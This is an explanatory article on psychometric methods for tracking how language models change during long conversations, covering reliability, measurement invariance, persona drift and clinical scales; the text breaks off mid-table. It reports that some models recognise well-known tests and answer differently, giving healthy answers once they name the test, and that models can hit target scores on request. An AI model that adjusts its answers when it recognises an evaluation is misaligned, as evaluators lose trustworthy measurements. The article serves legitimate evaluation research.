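# Designing many-item questionnaires to track how an AI model changes during long conversations

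## What a questionnaire score is and what tracking a conversation adds

A psychological questionnaire combines answers to many short questions into a score for something that can't be observed directly, such as sociability or low mood. Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, but since 2022 researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treated the scores as descriptions of the model. Most of these studies score a model once, with no prior conversation. To track a conversation, a researcher asks the same model the same questions at several points in one long exchange and looks for changes in the scores. A questionnaire that works well for scoring a model once can still fail to track change, and the usual statistics for judging questionnaires mostly describe how well they work for a single scoring.

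### From answers to a score

An item is one question or statement with its answer options. An instrument is a set of items with fixed rules for giving and scoring them. A common format pairs each statement with five options, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Agreeing with a questionnaire item can indicate either more or less of the trait being measured. *Is persona enough for personality?* (2024) prints in full the HEXACO-60, a personality inventory of 60 statements. Agreeing with its statement about wanting to attend a classical concert indicates more openness to experience, so that item is forward-keyed. Its statement about being bored in an art gallery is reverse-keyed, because agreeing with it indicates less openness. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, which on a scale from 1 to 5 means subtracting each from 6.

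Here is an invented four-item instrument for caution in a model's replies, with one set of answers.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Value after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would add a warning before giving advice. | forward | 4 | 4 |
| I would state a guess as if it were a fact. | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| I would check a claim before repeating it. | forward | 5 | 5 |
| I would answer at once, without asking what the user meant. | reverse | 3 | 3 |

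The values add up to 16, so the score is 16 ÷ 4 = 4.0. Some instruments report the sum instead, which changes only the units.

If the model picks 4 for every item regardless of its content, the values after flipping are 4, 2, 4 and 2, and the score is 3. With equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, any constant answer c gives (c + (6 − c)) ÷ 2 = 3, so a model that agrees with every item doesn't get a high caution score. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) required reversed items in its GPT-3 questionnaire because they help distinguish a consistent trend from arbitrary answering.

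The drawback of this protection is that a model that ignores the content of the items can get an ordinary human profile. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that human averages on such scales also sit near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A score of 3 could therefore reflect either moderate caution or answers that ignore what the items say, and only the raw answers can distinguish the two.

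### Traits, states and measurement error

A trait is a lasting tendency, while a state can change within hours or within a conversation. The wording of a questionnaire item usually shows which of the two it is meant to measure. The HEXACO-60 includes the trait item "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic", and a bad afternoon should hardly change the answer. For states, Limberger, Störkel and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing affective states in everyday life*, analysed diary data from people whose phones prompted them nine to 22 times a day to complete sentences beginning "At the moment I feel". Neither word implies inner experience when applied to a language model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in their review *Large language model psychometrics*, use such terms only for systematic patterns in what a model writes.

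Every score contains some error. In the standard account, an observed score is X = T + e, where T is the true score and e is the error. *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)* (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the true score as the average that an infinite number of administrations would give. This definition concerns a score's consistency and doesn't establish its accuracy.

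Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the formula:

reliability = true-score variance ÷ (true-score variance + error variance)

A reliability of 0.80 means that four fifths of the variance in scores comes from real differences among the particular subjects or occasions measured. The coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing which subjects or occasions those were.

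Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from how closely the items agree in a single sitting. Its standardized form is alpha = k·r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r̄), where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.4 give 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.73. Swan, Speyer and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring what matters in healthcare* that many researchers call 0.70 to 0.80 adequate, and that a very high value can be a sign of redundancy. For example, four paraphrases of one sentence might correlate at 0.9, which gives an alpha of 0.97 even though the four items cover no more than the one sentence does.

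Test-retest stability is the correlation between scores from giving the same questionnaire twice. This suits a trait, but for a state, a low correlation may be accurate because the subjects changed between tests. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* defines reliability as trait variance ÷ (trait variance + state variance), so real change lowers reliability just as noise does.

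The standard error of measurement is SD × √(1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and it is in the same units as the scores. If scores have an SD of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. A difference between two scores includes the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times larger, about 0.28. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the smallest detectable change at 95% confidence, here 0.55 points. *Psychometric evaluation of the subjective well-being measure GP-CORE* used this calculation to decide which of its elderly Swedish participants had really improved. By the same rule, if a model's caution score rises from 3.6 to 4.0, the difference is below 0.55 and could be measurement error.

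Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the intended reading of a score. A model that always picks option 4 produces perfectly repeatable numbers that contain no information, and Swan and colleagues state that reliability statistics are not evidence of validity. For tracking, the most relevant evidence is what they call responsiveness, meaning that the instrument's score should change with a better measure of the same thing.

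### Ranking models and detecting change

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) separates static measurement, which estimates one number per subject, from dynamic measurement, which estimates a series of values over time, called a trajectory. An instrument can estimate the single number well and miss the trajectory entirely. In the invented figures below, all three models become 0.8 points more cautious between turn 5 and turn 45.

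| Model | True level, turn 5 | True level, turn 45 | Score, turn 5 | Score, turn 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| C | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

The scores put the models in the right order both times, and the two columns of scores correlate above 0.99. A researcher could use them to identify the most cautious model, but would wrongly conclude from them that long conversations don't make models more cautious.

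Limberger and colleagues computed one reliability for differences between people and another for change within a person, and part of the gap between the two comes from how the formulas treat error. A person's average over the whole study spreads error over every item on every occasion, while a score at one moment spreads it over only that moment's items. For example, suppose each model answers four items at each of 20 checkpoints. Suppose also that true differences between models have a variance of 1.0, true change within a model 0.1, and the error in a single answer 0.4. Averaging four items reduces the error variance of one checkpoint score to 0.1, so the reliability of change within a model is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50. Averaging the same answers over all 20 checkpoints reduces the error variance to 0.005, so the reliability of the ranking of models is 1 ÷ 1.005, or about 0.995 (leaving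 aside stable differences in how particular models answer particular items).

Human data show a similar pattern. In the larger of their two samples, 353 young adults, Limberger and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.98 to 0.99 between people and 0.68 to 0.77 within them. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* reports a reliability of 0.99 between students for both positive and negative mood, but within students it was 0.48 for positive mood and 0.59 for negative mood. The widest gap is in *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity*, which used short memory tests on a phone. After three administrations, the reliability of differences between people was above 0.7, but the reliability of change from one session to the next was 0.17.

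How reliably a questionnaire ranks models also depends on which models are compared. If its error variance is 0.04, its reliability is 0.96 across a varied set of models with a true variance of 1.0, but 0.50 across closely related models with a true variance of 0.04, even though each score is equally precise. Krajcsi therefore distinguishes relative reliability, the ratio of true variance to total variance, from absolute reliability, the size of the error. Detecting change in one model depends on absolute reliability and on whether the items respond to the change.

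A measure can also detect an effect reliably but rank individuals poorly. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) examined laboratory tasks with this problem. In the Stroop task, for example, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. The effect is easy to reproduce, but if people differ little in its size, the task ranks them poorly. Similarly, if every model grew more tentative by the same amount, a questionnaire could register the shift clearly and still have low reliability across models. So alpha from a comparison of models is weak grounds for adopting or rejecting a questionnaire for tracking.

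Some items cannot track change because the answers are always at one end of the scale. In Limberger and colleagues' diary data, 30.8% of the healthy participants gave the same rating for "suspicious" at every prompt for a week.

### What is unusual about a model as a subject

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ye and colleagues express each step as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ). The probability of the next token depends on the text so far (the context) and on the parameters θ set during training.

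Parameters do change between versions of a product. Truong and colleagues tracked GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark through 2023, and its estimated safety ability rose from −0.63 in January to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November update. Within an ordinary conversation with one fixed version, the parameters θ do not change. If the answers at turn 45 differ systematically from those at turn 5, the cause must be the text that has accumulated between them. A model's state here means the effect of a given transcript on the output of a given set of parameters. Attributing a change to the transcript requires the researcher to control the whole context, including any hidden instructions or stored notes that a commercial service adds.

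At a checkpoint, a point chosen for measurement, a researcher can therefore copy the conversation so far, give the questionnaire to the copy (called a branch), record the answers and delete the copy. The main conversation continues from the saved text, and because only the context carries the past forward, the questions don't affect it. A person can't be copied this way, and people remember the previous questionnaire, get better at it or get bored. Truong and colleagues list practice and fatigue among the ways measuring can alter the thing measured. Measuring can also alter a model if the researcher asks the items in the main conversation, because the questions and answers then become context for every later reply.

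The researcher can also ask the same item many times from the same point in the conversation, with each repetition called a run. Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so five runs might return 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4. The average of many runs comes close to the "true" score, which is only hypothetical for people. Diary researchers can't repeat questions so freely. The mood questionnaire in Limberger and colleagues' data had two items per scale, because longer forms burden participants and lower the response rate.

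Runs are easy to repeat, but repeating them only reduces the noise from random sampling. An item that a model misreads will still be misread after a thousand runs. Fifty runs of one model also still count as one subject. Some researchers turn off the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which makes the answer identical every time. This consistency comes from the setting and isn't evidence that the answer would stay the same if the wording changed slightly.

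### From single tests to long conversations

Testing machines with human tests is older than language models. Ye and colleagues trace it to a program that Evans wrote in 1964 to solve parts of intelligence tests, and to calls in the early 2000s for a "psychometric AI" that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Researchers began giving language models personality inventories in 2022. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) describes giving small models, including GPT-2, a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality traits, 30 times. According to *LMLPA* (2024), Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg used the HEXACO-60 the same year. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) recast 50 Big Five statements, ten per trait, as sentences for BERT and GPT-2 to complete, and expressed the results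 as percentiles among roughly 1,015,000 people. All of this work used scores to describe a model in general, and none of it examined how they might change over a long conversation.

That question became pressing once researchers began to use models as stand-ins for people in simulated negotiations, classrooms and therapy sessions. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) argue that trust and group dynamics build up over many turns, so if a simulated person drifts halfway through, the results will be artefacts of the drift. In December 2025 they ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with seven models. Most conversations began with a description of a person with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, while a control group had no description. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD index scored from 0 to 36 (its self-report), and three of the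 seven models rated the text it had written (observer ratings). Those three therefore also rated their own writing.

The assigned persona explained 90.8% of the variance in the self-reports, and the turn at which the model answered explained none. For the high-symptom personas, the average self-report moved by 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18, while the observer ratings fell by 3.5. The models' self-descriptions may have held steady while the persona faded from their behaviour. Or the models may have answered from the persona description, which presumably stayed in the context throughout, so the self-reports could hardly have moved whatever the conversation contained. The design cannot separate these explanations. In a companion experiment on single texts, models with no persona reported an average of 14.7 points, while observers gave their texts 2.19, which is some reason to doubt that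 the self-reports described the writing.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) followed in May with 3,952 conversations and a checkpoint every three turns. Its observers rated only the three turns since the last checkpoint, which brings the rating much closer to a measure of state. Observers in the earlier study rated all the text up to each checkpoint, so the rating at turn 18 still reflected the first six turns and would understate a late change. The self-report at each checkpoint still came from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, the clinical questionnaire for human adults that supplied the index in January.

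## Why human personality and clinical scales suit models poorly

A human questionnaire such as the Conners' scales produces a score for any subject that picks an option for each item, whether or not the score means anything. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

Four problems make language models' scores hard to interpret. Some items are about the respondent's body, social life or past two weeks, and make no sense for a model, which has none of these. The scoring assumes that answers vary together as people's answers do. Models often score at one end of the scale, so their scores have little room to change. Models may also recognise the best-known tests from their training data. Fixing one problem can leave the others in place. For example, a researcher who rewrites an item to suit a chatbot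 still doesn't know whether the old scoring works.

### Items that assume a human life

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) say in *LLMs Aren't Human* that two standard Big Five items, "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around", don't apply to models. A model can still choose an answer to these items. It might answer as a typical person would, as a polite assistant should, or more or less at random, and researchers can't tell which from the score.

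Clinical scales also cover a set period. The GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, measures how often problems such as uncontrollable worry have bothered a person over the last two weeks. A model at turn 30 of a conversation has only those 30 turns of text to draw on. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots clinical questionnaires in a therapy-style conversation and changed phrases such as "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". The new wording fits a chatbot better, but unless the service stores notes, a model has no access to its other conversations and still can't answer from memory.

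Models often decline to answer items from human scales or give no usable answer. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 777 items from 21 human scales. With the original items and no further instructions, an average of 70.12% of replies were valid, ranging from 49.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87.26% for Gemini 2.0. Their example is a choice between making new friends at a party and chatting with old ones. A model might reply that an AI can't attend parties, or that both options are equally good, and neither reply reveals anything about extraversion.

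A short instruction to answer as someone taking a psychological test raised the share of valid answers to 90.40%. It also raised some scores by an average of 3.3% of the maximum, or about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and lowered others by an average of 2.1%. More elaborate role-play instructions moved scores about three times as far. These models are now old, but the trade-off probably applies to newer ones too. If the instruction shifted every checkpoint equally, the shift would cancel out of a trajectory. The harder problem is that a model playing a test-taker may describe the role, which stays the same throughout, instead of showing how the conversation has affected it.

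Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, treated missing answers as data. They gave seven human instruments to nine models, five times each in English and in Chinese, and coded an item as "NA" if the model never produced a valid option. The overall NA rate was 13.32%. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, at 1.94%. The rate also depended on the subject of the item. It was 35.56% on one extraversion scale and 27.44% on emotional stability, but below 3.4% on dominance and sadistic impulse. So a model may reject a cruel statement but decline to describe itself as outgoing or calm.

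An NA in this study could be a refusal, a statement that the item doesn't apply to an AI, or a reply in the wrong format. Shao and colleagues allowed up to five attempts at each item and kept the first valid answer, so the NA rate can be low even when a model often declines to answer. If a model declined an item half the time, independently at each attempt, the item would be recorded as NA in only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of administrations.

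Missing answers can also create false changes in a trajectory. Shao and colleagues follow the common rule of scoring each dimension as the mean of the items with valid answers. Suppose four items have the values 4, 4, 5 and 2 after flipping, for a mean of 3.75. If the model repeats the first three answers at the next checkpoint but declines the last item, the mean rises by 0.58 points to 4.33.

### Scoring that assumes people's answers

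Psychologists build a personality scale by giving many candidate items to a large sample of people and looking for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A statistical method called factor analysis finds the groups, and each group then stands for a factor, such as extraversion. Sühr and colleagues write the relation between one item and one factor as

X = a + λξ + e

where X is the answer, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the subject's true level of the trait and e is error. The intercept a is the answer to expect when ξ is zero. The loading λ equals Cov(X, ξ) ÷ Var(ξ), which is how far the answer rises on average when the trait rises by one unit. Test makers estimate these quantities from people, and anyone who uses the published scoring assumes that they hold for the new subject too.

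Measurement invariance is the condition that makes this assumption safe. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, an instrument is invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for all values of X, y and g

where F is the cumulative distribution of the answers. In words, among subjects with the same trait level, knowing the group doesn't help to predict the answer. A person and a model with equal extraversion would need to have the same chance of agreeing that they are the life of the party. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings are equal and lets the intercepts and errors differ.

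If the intercepts differ, a model and a person with the same trait level get different scores, so human percentiles and clinical cut-offs lose their meaning. A researcher who tracks one model can get around this, because a constant intercept drops out of the difference between two checkpoints:

X₂ − X₁ = λ(ξ₂ − ξ₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The intercept may shift during a conversation if the model starts to favour one end of the scale. The loading, λ, doesn't cancel out. If λ is close to zero for models, the answer hardly changes when the trait does, and more runs won't help because they only reduce the error, e.

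Sühr and colleagues examined one item from the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory. The item belongs to the open-mindedness factor and describes the respondent as inventive and as someone who "finds clever ways to do things". The researchers compared published loadings from 470 people with loadings from 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Factor | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
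| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

These are standardized loadings, so squaring one gives the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4. If a long conversation raised GPT-4's open-mindedness by one standard deviation, its answer would rise by 0.25 standard deviations, and a researcher who relied on the human loading would infer that open-mindedness had risen by only 0.42 standard deviations (0.25 ÷ 0.60). In GPT-4, the item also goes with neuroticism almost as strongly as with open-mindedness, so a higher answer could reflect either. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item is unusable for models, whether it works differently for them or open-mindedness isn't a meaningful dimension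 of their answers at all.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the 470 people differed from one another, whereas the 100 runs all came from one model with no assigned persona. Low loadings might therefore mean only that the runs differed by little besides chance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, partly answers this objection. In that study, the group created variation by telling the models to answer as different personas, or by setting the first answer at random, and still found no invariance between people and models.

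*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, July 2026) compared 244 models from 49 families, rather than personas. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five factors merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more, so any two of them shared roughly 85% or more of their variance. Models that had gone through alignment training (further training to make a model helpful and safe) scored closer to the socially desirable end than their base versions. The merged factor may mostly reflect how strongly a model gives the answers that people approve of, though a habit of favouring one end of the scale could also produce false profiles.

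For tracking, the merger matters more than the 3%. A scale that barely separates models could still detect change in a single model. But if four scales rank 244 models in nearly the same order, a researcher needs separate evidence before reporting that a conversation made a model less agreeable but no less conscientious. Correlations between models don't show whether the factors change separately within a conversation, and researchers can't assume they do just because the factors are separate in people.

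Zierahn and colleagues also assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items suit the subject and what they are supposed to measure. Items adapted for models were adequate, but the original human items were not. They then gave the best-rated inventory to the 244 models, so unsuitable wording is unlikely to be the whole reason the factors merged instead of reproducing the human five-factor structure.

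The relation between items and traits may also differ between languages. Xie and colleagues ran their scales in eight languages, and on 43 of 112 subscales the scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum, or about 0.25 to 1 point on a five-point scale. The largest gap was on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love, where the Arabic scores were higher. Shao and colleagues found that switching from English to Chinese raised some scores, such as respect for authority, and lowered others, such as agreeableness. These differences could come from a change in how the model tends to respond or in what the item means, and the two can't be told apart from the scores alone. If a user changes language halfway through a conversation and the questionnaire switches too, the language effect could be mistaken for a change in the model.

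### Scores near the ends of the scale

Models tend to describe themselves favourably. Zierahn and colleagues' March review found that in most studies, models scored high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Shao and colleagues compared nine models with people on a 50-item Big Five instrument. On four of the five dimensions, the models' scores were generally higher than people's and closer together. In Sühr and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment, the model answered 18 of the 60 items identically in all 100 runs.

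A large change can be hard to see when a model's answers are near the end of the scale. Suppose a model always answers 4 or 5, picking 5 in 99.9% of runs at first and in 97% of runs 40 turns later. The odds of picking 5 have fallen from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, but the average answer has moved only from 4.999 to 4.97. With 20 runs at the later checkpoint, the most likely result is still 20 fives.

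Scores near the minimum in an empty conversation can still rise a long way when the context changes. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They used the state half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has 20 items such as "I am tense" and total scores from 20 to 80. They gave GPT-4 each item in a separate prompt, either alone or after a text of about 300 words. Some texts were distressing first-person accounts of events such as a car accident or an ambush, and others were calming mindfulness exercises.

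| Text before each item | Mean score | SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 3.96 |
| Distressing account | 67.8 | 8.94 |
| Distressing account, then calming exercise | 44.4 | 10.74 |

In people, a score of 20 to 37 counts as little or no anxiety and 45 or more as high anxiety. Neutral texts raised the scores less than any of the distressing accounts did, so reading a text first doesn't explain the whole rise. The SDs aren't directly comparable because the first describes five repeated administrations, while the other two mostly reflect differences between the texts.

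GPT-4's baseline score was too close to the bottom of the scale for a researcher to detect a fall by comparing two single administrations. Taking 3.96 as the standard error of one administration, the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × √2 × 3.96, or about 11 points, and the baseline is only 10.8 points above the lowest possible score. Even a drop to the minimum would have been indistinguishable from measurement error. This estimate is rough because the SD comes from only five administrations. Averaging more of them would reduce the error, but the scale would still have far more room to register a rise than a fall. The account of military trauma raised the mean to 77.2, which left less than three points for any further rise.

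A change of 37 points is far outside that error, so what a model has just read can strongly affect its score on a state scale. What the change represents is less clear. When "I am tense" came straight after a first-person account of an ambush, GPT-4 may have continued the story and answered as the narrator. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for the model's reported scores. They cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts increased biased answers, but they didn't measure any behaviour beyond the scores themselves. They also didn't test a conversation, because they put each item in a fresh prompt, directly after the text. They ran the study between November 2023 and March 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

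### Tests that models may recognise

Famous questionnaires appear in textbooks, papers and websites, so they are probably in training data too. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four of them, including a 44-item Big Five inventory. The models were poor at reciting items word for word, partly because some refused or paraphrased. But when given an item with its key word removed (such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved"), the models supplied the missing word 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

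The models were much more accurate about the scoring. They matched items to the traits those items measure with an average F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The strongest models also correctly identified how many points each option earns, including on reverse-keyed items. When told to answer so as to reach a target score, GPT-5 missed it by an average of 0.11 points, compared with 0.44 across all 21 models.

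Any competent reader of English can connect "reserved" with extraversion without remembering the questionnaire, so the high matching score is weaker evidence of contamination than the recalled key words are. Reaching a score on request shows that a model can produce almost any profile when only the instruction changes, but it doesn't show that the model aims for a score unprompted.

Khadangi and colleagues provide some evidence that recognition affects ordinary answers. In a study that first appeared in late 2025 and was revised in July 2026, they addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked them open questions about their past and present. With the models still in that role, they then gave them more than 20 human questionnaires, presenting each one both one item per turn and all in a single prompt.

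Scores differed depending on whether a model received the items one at a time or all at once, sometimes by nearly the full range of the scale. In its extended thinking mode, ChatGPT scored the maximum on a worry questionnaire when given one item at a time, but close to the minimum when it saw the whole questionnaire. On the GAD-7, the same mode scored in the range that counts as moderate anxiety in people when given one item at a time, while most versions of ChatGPT scored zero when given the whole test. ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and then gave healthy answers. Gemini often kept reporting symptoms after identifying the test, so recognizing a test doesn't lower scores in every model.

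The format could also matter for reasons other than recognition. A model that sees all the items at once can make its answers consistent with each other, and it has fewer turns to settle into the client role. Running a newly written scale in both formats would help separate these explanations, since no model could recognise it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who gives items singly at one checkpoint and together at the next could record a large change that comes entirely from the format.

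The questioner's manner mattered as much. In a further experiment of 100 sessions, Khadangi and colleagues gave the GAD-7 one item at a time and varied how the therapist spoke. Scores fell in the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm manner, 96% with a cognitive-therapy style, and none with a neutral manner or one that set firm boundaries. In the sense used here, this is a genuine effect of the transcript on the model's output. The scores can't support calling it anxiety, and Khadangi and colleagues use the human ranges only to describe where the answers fall. A user who grows friendlier over 40 turns might raise a model's "anxiety" score in the same way. Claude declined the client role throughout, so a comparison across model families would have had no scores for Claude.

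### What speaks for human scales

The main evidence for human scales comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. They found reliable personality scores in large instruction-tuned models (models with further training in following instructions) and could steer the scores by describing a personality in the prompt. Zierahn and colleagues add in their March review that the described personality also affected the social media posts the models wrote. These results show that models' answers to human items are not always noise. They also suggest that at least some scores correspond to behaviour when an explicit instruction shapes both.

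Other results support this. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and moral views had acceptable reliability when small details of the wording changed, but considerably lower reliability when the answer options were reordered. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of nine models produced a set of answers. Using only the item scores, the classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time, against 11% for guessing. This is compatible with the 3% figure from Zierahn and colleagues, because small differences can be consistent enough for a classifier to use, especially with 157 items to learn from.

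None of this shows that a human scale can track one model through a conversation. A prompt that describes an extravert names the trait or nearly does, and the items use much the same vocabulary, so a model can change its score by matching the two. Han and colleagues' target-score results show that models are well able to do this. A long technical argument or a run of complaints from a user contains no such description. Researchers can also prompt for personalities as far apart as they like, while a conversation may change a model only slightly. A scale that separates a strong introvert from a strong extravert may miss a shift of a quarter of a point.

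There is little evidence about whether models' personality scores are stable over time, even outside a conversation. Zierahn and colleagues' March review cites two studies in which repeated Big Five tests gave similar scores and one, by Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, that found limited stability. It is also uncertain whether scores reflect behaviour when no one has told the model to adopt a personality. Jung and colleagues found that scores on all three of their tests did not reflect what the models did in related tasks. A study more relevant to tracking change during conversations would vary the conversation without naming any trait, then compare the model's questionnaire answers with its other output.

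## Deciding which changes to track

A questionnaire can detect only the changes its items cover. If every item is about caution, the scores may stay flat while a model grows more flattering, however well written the items are. To choose what to track, researchers should therefore start with evidence of how models change during conversations.

Some researchers assign a model a persona, such as a student with ADHD, and check whether the model keeps it up. Others assign no persona and watch the model's default character, which for most chatbots is a helpful assistant. The same behaviour can mean opposite things in the two cases. If a simulated patient starts giving tidy advice, it has slipped out of its persona, but such advice is normal from a chatbot.

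### Assigned personas that fade

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites early work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that the opening instructions lose influence as more text follows them. Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models gradually stopped following rules that a user had set and returned to their default behavior.

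In their ADHD study, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured this fading with self-reports and observer ratings. Each model described a typical workday, and a neutral partner kept the conversation going with short, open questions. The table shows the average scores on the 36-point index.

| Persona | Self-report at turns 6, 12, 18 | Observer rating at turns 6, 12, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
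| Moderate symptoms | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
| Low symptoms | 0.76, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.29 |
| None | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.38, 1.52, 1.79 |

The observer rating for the high-symptom persona fell by between 1.3 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 5.5 points (GPT 5.1). The low-symptom ratings started so close to zero that they could barely fall.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the persona description was still in context when the models reported on themselves. The description for high symptoms lists careless mistakes, unfinished projects and inner restlessness, and the questionnaire covers the same clinical symptoms. One way to test whether the models answered from the description would be to delete it from the branch before asking the items, leaving only the conversation.

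The fall in observer ratings could also have other explanations. The conversation may have moved on to subjects where symptoms rarely show, and the neutral partner gave the models little reason to show them. Agreement among the observers also fell as the text grew longer, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

On the other hand, each rating covered all the text so far, which may understate the fading. If each rating was a plain average over equal six-turn stretches, the high-symptom ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would correspond to 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three separate stretches (for the last, 3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3 = 11.4). The fall would then be 6.1 points instead of 3.5.

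The first checkpoint came at turn 6, so these figures miss any earlier change. In the companion experiment on single texts, observers rated the high-symptom persona 20.0 on average for the same workday task, 2.5 points higher than at turn 6. A single long text and a conversation aren't strictly comparable, but fading before turn 6 would produce a gap in this direction.

Leins and colleagues measured earlier and more often. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, counting each message from either side as a turn. Four models played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who were telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four models rated only those four turns on an 18-item scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 control conversations, where nobody reminded the model of its persona, the average rating fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28.

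The decline was fastest at the start. After turn 8, the fitted decline was about 2.39 points per checkpoint, or roughly 12 points over the last five intervals. The other 8 points or so, 40% of the total fall, came between turns 4 and 8. A researcher who first measured at turn 8 would have reported a fall of about 12 points instead of 20.

Leins and colleagues put the break at turn 8 because their reminders could first take effect after that turn, but the data don't show a sharp bend there. A smooth logarithmic curve also fitted much better than a straight line. The ratings were still falling at turn 28, so we can't tell where they would have levelled off. All four raters were models that also played the student, and no human checked the ratings.

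The study had no self-reports, but its reminders help explain why self-reports might stay steady. In some conversations, Leins and colleagues inserted a two-sentence note to tell the model to remember its persona, without repeating the description. This slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, so the model could evidently still use the original description when reminded of it. A questionnaire about inattention and restlessness may also remind the model of its persona, which would make the persona seem stronger in the answers than in the conversation.

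### Changes that a total score hides

A questionnaire's total score can stay steady even when one part of a persona changes a lot. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked models to play five patients from published case reports. The models then completed the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, which has 28 items, most of them scored from 0 to 6. Its four subscales are Restraint (such as dieting and food rules), Eating Concern, Shape Concern and Weight Concern, and the global score is their average.

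In one experiment, five models each held conversations of nine questions and nine replies, with checkpoints after the third, sixth and ninth. The questions covered a Friday night with leftover pizza and cake, a corporate lunch, and the past week's eating. Haase and colleagues shuffled the order of these topics, so a change between checkpoints couldn't simply come from one topic always being last. Global scores rose for four of the five models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. These are the averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with changes calculated before rounding:

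| Score | After reply 3 | After reply 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4.90 | 5.63 | +0.74 |
| Eating Concern | 5.39 | 5.49 | +0.10 |
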